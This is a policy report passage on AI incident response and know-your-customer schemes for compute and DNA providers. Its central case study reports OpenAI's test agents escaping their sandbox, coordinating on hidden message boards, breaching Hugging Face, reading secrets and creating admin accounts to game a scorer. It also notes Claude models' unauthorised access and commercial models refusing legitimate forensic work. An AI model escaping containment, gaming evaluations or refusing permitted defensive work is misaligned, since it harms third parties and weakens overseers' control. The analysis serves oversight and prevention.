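This is a serious objection to copying the nuclear thresholds, but a weaker one to having thresholds at all. Wasil and colleagues drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. A trigger can be based on the state of the developer's own controls, which is easier to establish than a model's intentions. Staff can tell whether monitoring has stopped or a shutdown command has failed, even if they disagree about why.

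The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island supports this reply. Reactor physics was well understood by then, yet the operators misjudged what was happening inside their reactor for hours. Officials outside the plant lost time because they had no adequate plan for evacuating residents, and a better theory of reactors would not have given them one. A drill could have exposed the lack of a plan. At an AI developer, a drill could show that the person on call isn't authorized to withdraw a model, or that nobody has the cloud provider's after-hours phone number.

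Fixed triggers work only for dangers that leave a visible sign. If a model hides what it is doing and every control appears normal, even well-rehearsed staff will not declare an emergency. The developer would need staff who can raise an alarm on suspicion alone, as O'Brien and colleagues also recommended.

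## How OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. The agents copied credentials, source code and some private data. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, later studied the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

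OpenAI could have ended the evaluation without cutting off any customers, so it did not face the disruption that makes developers reluctant to withdraw a product. Its main difficulty was recognising that it had a reason to stop. Both companies have published detailed timelines, which show how the time was spent.

### Three warnings before the break-in

The first warning came in late May, when an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board. Agents that should have been working in isolation left notes for one another there. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say in its technical report of 26 August whether the team told anyone.

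On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

The third warning was an outage late on 4 July, when the agents' activity overloaded an internal software service. The next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions. They also reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

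According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not know the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. But one team had seen the board in May, and on-call responders had identified it a week before the outage. The company had no reliable way to get this information to the people who decided whether to restart.

The people who responded treated the outage as a security flaw and repaired it competently. Nobody seems to have had the job of asking why OpenAI's own agents had attacked the service, or whether they would try again. O'Brien and colleagues intended their "extremely high bar" for a model's return to apply to catastrophes. The July outage was far from one, but two days was still a short time to establish that the agents would behave differently.

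Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called OpenAI's failure to add monitoring after it learned that agents were exploiting the service "nothing short of negligence". Unlike some criticism of OpenAI, this mostly doesn't depend on hindsight. By 5 July, responders knew that someone had taken over the service, and staff had linked earlier suspicious activity there to an evaluation. Closer monitoring was an obvious precaution even if nobody could have predicted an attack on another company.

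### Hugging Face's side

The agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. By the afternoon they were running commands there, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of servers. The intrusion ended on Monday 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its monitoring uses language models to sort through security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff closed the entry points, replaced credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and informed law enforcement. They published their account on Thursday 16 July, before they knew whose agents were responsible. One of the improvements they listed is that a severe alert now reaches a responder within minutes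 on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend alerts had been slower.

To find out what the attacker had done, the responders had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first gave the logs to leading commercial models, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the guardrails could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused "a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

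The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face reports that the AI analysis took hours, while such work usually takes days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. The company advised defenders to have a model they can run themselves chosen and tested before an emergency. It did not take the episode as an argument against guardrails on commercial models.

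Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident for corporate security chiefs, gives the same advice in a post for SANS, a security training organisation: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its vetted access programme for defenders, but only after the forensic work had begun using GLM-5.2. Vetted access helps in the first hours only if the victim has enrolled beforehand, and a company can't always know that it will need to.

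The refusals may have prevented some misuse elsewhere, but here they slowed Hugging Face down and did not restrain the attacker. Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost. It avoided a longer delay because a capable open-weight model was available.

### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had described an autonomous system that appeared to use tools for security research, and OpenAI had been running large numbers of agents on hacking tests that same week. OpenAI does not report having checked its own agents at that point.

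At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of internal credentials. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including keys to other systems, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Microsoft aims to take a first containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. OpenAI has not said when it declared this one, so its response can't be compared exactly with that target, but containment within an hour of the alert would have come before the agents read those secrets.

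In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used as message boards. They also found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of its own breach, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. It blocked the evaluation completely that day and announced its responsibility on 21 July.

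The companies made the connection almost by accident, when they compared evidence. They might have made it on 17 July if Hugging Face had already found the server name and OpenAI had asked about the attacker as well as its own data. Companies that suffer or investigate an AI attack could routinely compare evidence on their first call.

Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the evaluation. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, and had locked away the models' trained parameters. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all remaining training and use of the main model. It then found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down on 29 July. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that a developer must know where every copy of its model is running, but OpenAI took nine days to find the last one within its own research systems.

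Some of the response went well. The alert on 19 July worked, and responders preserved the files that were later used to identify the victim. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day responders recognised the connection, and told the public the next day.

### Where the time went

The table calculates the main delays from the two companies' accounts. Where they gave only a date, the figure is in whole days.

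| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees unusual activity, about 26 May | Agents first obtain Hugging Face's internal data, 11 July | About 46 days |
| OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue, 27 June | Same | 14 days |
| OpenAI resumes evaluations, 7 July | Same | 4 days |
| Agents first obtain internal data, 11 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, 16 July | 5 days |
| Same | OpenAI's monitoring raises the alert, 19 July | 8 days, 7 hours |
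| Same | OpenAI tells Hugging Face of its role, 20 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the breach, 16 July | OpenAI links it to its agents, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | Responders begin stopping the evaluation | 5 hours, 34 minutes |
| OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | OpenAI tells the public, 21 July | 1 day |

Most of the delay after the break-in was in detecting it. When OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in 2025 that flattered users, their feedback helped the company notice the fault about two days after the release was complete. An internal evaluation has no users to report problems, so the developer depends on its own monitoring or on hearing from a victim.

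A rule requiring developers to report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it, like the one proposed in 2025, would have made little difference here. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it recognised its own role, but that was nine days after the harm began. A developer with poor monitoring can discover an incident late and still meet such a deadline.

The accounts differ on several dates. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), dates the campaign from 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations on another company's servers. OpenAI dates the compromise itself to 11–13 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses an OpenAI conference talk to date the customer enquiry to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report. That report's introduction dates the first containment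 measures to 20 July, but its detailed timeline shows responders stopping runs on the evening of 19 July.

A more serious dispute concerned who discovered the problem. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had found the activity internally, but gave no date. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had known nothing until after the attack was contained, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI told Reuters its story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. The August report largely supports Reuters's account. OpenAI's monitoring did find suspicious activity, but three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI needed another day to connect the two.

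Both companies also corrected their early statements. On 28 July, OpenAI clarified that the "pre-release model" it had blamed was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It added that agents had used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face initially gave the impression that the agents had breached Modal, a cloud company. As Forlini reports, it later clarified that they had exploited a Modal customer's unsecured application.

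### OpenAI's explanation and its new rules

OpenAI at first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It later concluded that the agents had turned to misaligned strategies because their tasks were hard. This helps explain the July restart, since a security team can patch a flaw without making an agent less ready to look for another. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that a response may need several specialist teams.

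OpenAI published two accounts of the intrusion on 26 August. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have". "Should have" is fairer, given what responders knew on 27 June. In the blog post, OpenAI also admitted to weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings.

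OpenAI also blames gaps in its monitoring. It had automated systems that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. The alert would also have gone to human responders, who had let the run continue in June.

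The company announced several changes to its response process:

- Chain-of-thought monitoring is now compulsory for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools.
- The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- Engineers are building tools to stop all evaluations of a given kind at once, and to end a run automatically if nobody answers the page.
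- A new protocol for misaligned behaviour will specify what staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a run, notify those affected or approve a restart.

The protocol addresses the question of authority that O'Brien and colleagues left open. The 30-minute rule is an improvement because uncertainty now leads to a pause, but it might not have stopped the run on 27 June. That alert was genuine, and staff understood roughly what had caused it but judged it tolerable. The new rule would have applied only if OpenAI had rated the alert severe enough, and in August the company was still working out its severity levels. Its published plan includes automated attacks on its own defences but mentions no drills for the people who answer the alerts.

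OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The pause was planned to last two weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

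### What outsiders were able to check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate while its own inquiry was still running. Three of their researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand records of agents' work. They took no payment. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders so early and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

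They did not judge OpenAI's response. Its investigation and planned fixes were outside their remit, and they mainly studied 7–13 July, which ended six days before the alert that prompted the investigation. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

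OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI and its lawyers. The public account of what happened inside OpenAI on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Hugging Face's evidence can confirm the attack and the contact between the companies, but it cannot show why staff let the June run continue. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the outside investigation "terrifying". The Decoder reports that METR has since urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, with enough access to search training data for earlier examples. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, so a court may obtain more of the internal record.

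### Anthropic's pause

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside evaluator's test environment mistakenly gave them internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. During the pause it built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. It also asked outside testers to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits and monitor it continuously. Both kinds of testing had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic added live monitoring before restarting, which OpenAI had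 not done on 7 July. Anthropic had previously reviewed most evaluations only by sampling records afterwards, and it acknowledged that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It has not given exact dates for the pauses or published an independent check of the new measures.

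## Customer checks in banking and for sellers of computing power

In the opening example, a developer refused a would-be extortionist because his consultancy was three weeks old and had no clients. The law has required banks to make this kind of check for decades. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) call banking the most mature use of know-your-customer (KYC) checks and propose that companies renting out large amounts of computing power follow the same model.

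### How a bank checks a customer

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets the international standard for customer checks in banking. The tenth of its 40 recommendations covers these checks, and member countries put the recommendations into effect through their own laws. The main US law is the Bank Secrecy Act, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces.

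Suppose a small import company wants an account. The bank goes through seven steps:

1. Identify the customer. Before opening an account, a US bank must obtain at least a name and an address, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners.
2. Verify the identity. FATF asks for "reliable, independent source documents, data or information", in the text given by CFATF's *Recommendation 10*. The bank might look up the importer in a company register.
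3. Find the people who really own the company. FinCEN has defined a beneficial owner as anyone who has substantial control of a company or owns at least 25% of it. If a second company owns the importer, the bank has to look behind that one too.
4. Rate the risk. The bank finds out what the account is for and builds a "customer risk profile", a term from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification programs for banks, savings associations, credit unions* (2018). An importer that expects a few payments a month from shops would rate lower than one that plans to deposit cash every day.
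5. Apply enhanced due diligence if the risk is high. The bank might ask for invoices, or for proof of where the owner's money came from. FATF also publishes a list of countries with weak safeguards and calls for deeper checks on customers from them.
6. Monitor the account. Software and staff compare the importer's transactions with what the bank knows about its business.
7. Report suspicion to the state. A US bank sends FinCEN a report on suspicious activity, and a separate one whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day.

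Monitoring and reporting continue for as long as the account is open. The bank's board must approve the whole programme, according to the eCFR.

### TD Bank

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Its anti-money-laundering programme had looked adequate on paper.

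The main failure was in monitoring. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank didn't monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. For example, it didn't automatically check most cheques. It also added no new monitoring scenarios between 2014 and late 2022, although it introduced new services such as the payment system Zelle.

Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts. One network gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 so that they would keep processing its cash deposits. In another scheme, five employees helped launderers by issuing dozens of cash machine cards for withdrawals in Colombia. FinCEN describes a launderer who often carried his cash into branches in bags. The bank left his name off more than 500 reports, covering over $400 million.

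Staff knew something was wrong. One manager wrote to another about a laundering scheme, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL", according to Fortune (2024). But senior executives had imposed what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which its budget could not grow from year to year even as its profits and risks grew. The bank postponed or cancelled improvements to its controls. Regulators and its own internal auditors repeatedly reported problems with the monitoring, but it stayed much the same until 2022. In an earlier case, FinCEN had fined the bank $37.5 million for failing to report suspicious transactions linked to a Ponzi scheme in Florida.

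TD Bank's penalties totaled $3.1 billion, including $1.89 billion to the Justice Department and $1.3 billion to FinCEN, the largest penalty FinCEN had ever imposed on a deposit-taking bank. Some of the agencies' amounts overlap. PYMNTS's *Regulators Tell TD Bank How to Fix AML Failures* reports that another regulator restricted the bank's growth.

Other firms have also left known faults in place. FinCEN fined a US broker-dealer $125 million, partly because it had not fixed monitoring problems identified in 2018, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. More than 50,000 foreign currency transfers, worth over $10 billion, had gone unmonitored. An AI developer could fail in the same way if it checked customers carefully at sign-up but didn't pay anyone to monitor what they did afterwards.

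### What the checks achieve and what they cost

Banks take the checks more seriously when regulators enforce them. Egan and Heim write that from 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply across the industry. Evasion also rose, with some customers splitting large cash deposits into several of less than $10,000. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime.

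The amount of crime the checks prevent is much harder to measure. Fines and reports reflect banks' failures and effort, but criminals who give up leave no record. The Justice Department described TD Bank as the "bank of choice" for several laundering organisations. If criminals seek out banks with weak checks, strong checks probably hinder them. But they may move to another bank, so one bank's success doesn't necessarily benefit society.

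LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the US and $274.1 billion worldwide on financial crime compliance in 2022. These figures cover more than KYC. The 2024 federal budget allocated only $229 million to FinCEN, so private companies, and ultimately their customers, bear nearly all of the cost.

Critics also object that the checks shut out honest people. Someone without standard documents or a fixed address can struggle to open an account, although US rules allow a person with no street address to give that of a relative or another contact. If enhanced due diligence costs more than an account earns, a bank also saves money by closing the account, whether or not the customer has done anything wrong. A charity working in Myanmar is at obvious risk, since FATF had Myanmar on its high-risk list in August 2023, along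 with Iran and North Korea. Some experts whom Uuk and colleagues surveyed in 2024 had a similar worry about KYC for AI.

### Why most flagged customers are honest

In a hypothetical example, an AI developer has one million customers, of whom 100 are malicious. Its check catches 90% of the malicious customers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

The check finds 90 of the 100 malicious customers. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest customers, or 1%. Malicious customers are so rare that they make up less than 1% of the 10,089 customers flagged, even though the check is right about 99% of the time. If the developer refused everyone flagged, it would turn away about 111 honest customers for every malicious one.

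The developer could improve on this by giving flagged customers a second check before deciding, or by checking only those who ask for a dangerous capability. In the table, the second check is as accurate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first's. In the last row, 10,000 customers ask for the capability, including 50 of the malicious ones.

| Who is checked | Malicious customers caught | Honest customers flagged | Malicious share of those flagged |
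|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, once | 90 of 100 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Everyone, then flagged customers again | 81 of 100 | About 100 | 45% |
| Only those who ask for the dangerous capability | 45 of 50 | About 100 | 31% |

When a cheap automatic check flags a customer, the developer should therefore ask further questions before refusing them. At half an hour each, reviewing all 10,089 cases would take staff about 5,000 hours, or nearly three people's work for a year, which a large developer can afford. The second check lets nine more malicious customers through, so the developer still has to monitor accounts. The assumption that the two checks make mistakes independently is also optimistic, since an honest customer with unusual papers may fail both for the same reason.

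If the developer checks only customers who want the dangerous capability, it leaves 990,000 people unchecked. They include the other 50 malicious customers, who keep their ordinary service. This is acceptable only if the ordinary service can't be used to do much damage. OpenAI follows the same principle when it vets customers for access to its cybersecurity models.

### A scheme for sellers of computing power

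Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed detailed checks on the very small group of customers who could train a frontier model. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, which most AI developers rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft or Amazon because building their own data centres is impractical.

Their threshold is based on the total number of arithmetic operations a customer buys. They suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have qualified. Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out the total without looking at a customer's data. For example, if each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, a customer with 10,000 chips would reach 10<sup>26</sup>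 operations, California's line for a frontier model, in about 290 days.

Warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold would prompt the provider to begin its checks, and the provider would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team and most customers need computing power far below or far above the threshold.

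The government would have to keep adjusting the threshold. Developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. But training runs also keep growing, so a fixed threshold would apply to more companies each year.

Above the threshold, a provider would collect much the same information as a bank: proof of incorporation, the names of directors and owners, and the purpose of the work. It would check these details against government registers, identify any companies to which the customer sublets computing power, keep records, and watch for usage that doesn't fit the stated purpose. It would also report to the government any customers who match a high-risk profile. The profile might include organisations on US sanctions lists, those whose funding is unclear, and those asking for much more computing power than the most advanced models normally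 need.

Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the US Commerce Department to run the scheme. It would work with industry on the threshold and requirements, order providers to suspend customers who break the rules, and impose real penalties on providers that neglect their duties. They recommended penalties because the Bank Secrecy Act went unenforced for its first decade. They also suggested rewards for whistleblowers, and legal guidance so that providers could share information about customers without breaking competition law.

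Providers need to share information because customers could split their purchases to stay below reporting thresholds, as in structuring in banking. If a customer bought a quarter of the threshold amount from each of four companies, none of them would receive even the first warning. Splitting the work would make training less efficient, since training runs best on one closely connected cluster, but a government-backed developer might accept that. Such a developer could also use shell companies to hide its identity.

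The scheme would miss less advanced models that need little computing power, some of which already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Egan and Heim leave these models to other safeguards. In biology, such safeguards include screening customers who order synthetic DNA.

### The gap in export controls

The scheme was also meant to help close a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet.

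Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals. They thought American cloud companies would lose business while China built its own supply or found another source. They also argued that renting out computing power gives the US more control than selling chips, because a provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip. They proposed requiring a licence only when a provider wanted to supply above-threshold computing power to a company on the Entity List, the US list of organisations subject to special export restrictions.

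### From the 2024 rule to the present

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule with some of the same features. The rule would have required American providers of rented computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of foreign customers, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The department could have exempted some providers and restricted service to customers from certain countries. Providers would also have had to report any deal with a foreign customer that they knew could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included being aware that this was highly probable.

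Egan and Heim proposed checking a few very large customers, American or foreign. The Commerce Department's proposed rule covered foreign customers generally, including small ones, but not American customers. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, called the rule's definition of infrastructure "expansive" and its requirements potentially burdensome. The definition included services such as domain name resolution, which translates web addresses into numbers and has little to do with training AI.

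The department appears never to have completed the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The proposal rested on two presidential orders. President Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, in January 2025. The other, Trump's 2021 order on customer identification, was still listed in a presidential notice in the Federal Register that extended the related national emergency beyond April 2026. The department could therefore still revive the identification duty, but it would need another basis for requiring reports on AI training.

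Congress has tried to close the export gap more directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, does not treat cloud services as exports. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled chips and decide which chips and customers to cover. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) reports that a companion bill was still awaiting a vote at the end of July in the Senate, where an earlier version had stalled. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

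A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Two House members introduced it in June 2026, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

BIS has meanwhile used its existing power over chip exports. In January 2026 it began reviewing sales of certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). One condition, published in the Federal Register, is that the buyer must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

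A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers companies with a parent in one of those countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. They must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including indirect owners, according to a passage quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by spreading work across several sites.

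The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast the chips can calculate. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a rating of about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the limit. At the speed assumed in the earlier illustration, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than the frontier developers Egan and Heim had in mind.

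However, the rule covers them only if they have ties to the listed countries. A British start-up could rent a hundred times as much computing power, and the rule would not require anyone to ask what it was building. The rule also applies only to exported chips, so it does not cover a chip that an American company installs in Texas. BIS (2026) describes its concern as data centres in third countries. The Senate bill would matter more for Chinese companies that rent chips inside the US.

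These measures narrow the gap in export controls. Egan and Heim proposed requiring cloud providers to identify every customer who could train a frontier model, but none of the measures in force requires this.

### Who trains a model and who uses it

If the US adopted the full scheme, the government would know who was training the most powerful models but would learn very little about who was using them, a question Egan and Heim set aside.

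The extortionist who wanted to attack hospitals sends his requests to the developer's model rather than renting chips himself. The cloud company that runs the computers may know only the developer as its customer. The developer holds his account, so it is in a much better position to check him.

The number of customers to check also differs greatly. A cloud provider might have only a few customers who could train a frontier model, each spending tens of millions of dollars, so it can afford to investigate every one. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and any of them could seek dangerous help with a few cents' worth of computing power. A developer with that many users could not investigate them all in such detail, so it has to rely on cheap checks, monitoring, and closer scrutiny of the few who want dangerous capabilities.

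Cloud providers could help identify people who run open-weight models on rented chips, but a single user would usually fall far below a threshold designed for training. Providers may also struggle to tell training from running models at large scale, because both can keep many chips busy and some providers offer "confidential" computing that prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how a customer wants the chips connected, which tends to differ between training and running models.

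They also mention the case of an AI agent that tries to rent computers in order to copy itself. A provider that insisted on dealing with a real legal entity would refuse the agent, but this would not stop an agent that had stolen someone else's account.

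## Customer checks in gene synthesis and biological AI tools

Banks and cloud providers look mainly at the customer, because money and computing time reveal little about how they will be used. A company that makes DNA to order can also inspect the product. Customers send it a genetic sequence, written in chemical letters called nucleotides, and the company builds and ships the molecule. Researchers use the service to develop vaccines, but someone else could use it to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. AI tools that design proteins and genomes raise a similar concern, but their output is much harder to judge.

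### How a DNA company screens an order

In 2009 five large DNA companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a screening protocol, which they updated in 2017. The consortium had 23 members by 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

The company checks whether the sequence resembles part of a known pathogen or toxin. Elegen, for example, follows the protocol and uses automated analysis and manual review to assign every sequence one of the consortium's risk levels, according to its *Biosecurity Screening*.

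The company also checks the buyer. Under the protocol, only verified government laboratories, universities and industrial laboratories "demonstrably engaged in legitimate research" may buy genes from regulated pathogens or toxins, according to SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy*. Members don't sell synthetic genes to distributors or resellers, who could pass them on to anyone.

Gene synthesis companies can still fill an order that has been flagged. In voluntary guidance from 2010, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommended follow-up screening whenever either the sequence or the customer raised concerns. If a university laboratory orders a gene for a regulated toxin, for example, the company might ask what the project is and whether the university's biosafety committee has approved it. If the answers check out, the company ships the gene and keeps a record; otherwise, it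 can refuse the order and report it. In later guidance, HHS also recommended that customers verify anyone they pass such material to.

### The 1918 influenza test

In 2024 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a Senate committee that his team had tested these checks with the FBI's approval. The team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 DNA companies, and 36 of them shipped the fragments. The team received enough DNA to make the virus three times over, according to Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*.

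The supposed customer had no ties to influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. The delivery address was an office without laboratory space. Only one company recognised the hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024).

Companies can skip voluntary screening, and some do so to save money, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). But the test also exposed failures among companies that had promised to screen. Twelve of the 13 IGSC members in the sample shipped, as did 24 of the 25 other companies, so membership made almost no difference. The consortium tested companies' screening when they joined but, as EBRC noted, did not require retesting.

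The buyers were experts who knew what they were testing, so the result doesn't show how the companies would have handled a less skilled customer. The buyers' expertise does more to explain why the sequence checks failed than why the customer checks did, because a company doesn't need to know genetics to notice that an office has no laboratory.

The companies had broken no law, because no US law regulated DNA synthesis. By the time of the hearing, the IGSC had asked Congress to regulate the industry. Esvelt explained that its members don't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. The consortium's chair and the heads of several DNA companies later signed the Foundation for American Innovation's open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. Careful companies have a commercial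 reason to want mandatory screening, since they now pay for checks that their careless rivals skip.

### The US rules in 2026

The US government has so far made screening a condition of its research funding. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from companies that follow its screening rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months.

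The replacement, issued on 5 November 2026, will take full effect in October 2027. The table draws on *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, and on the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's account of the 2024 framework.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same |
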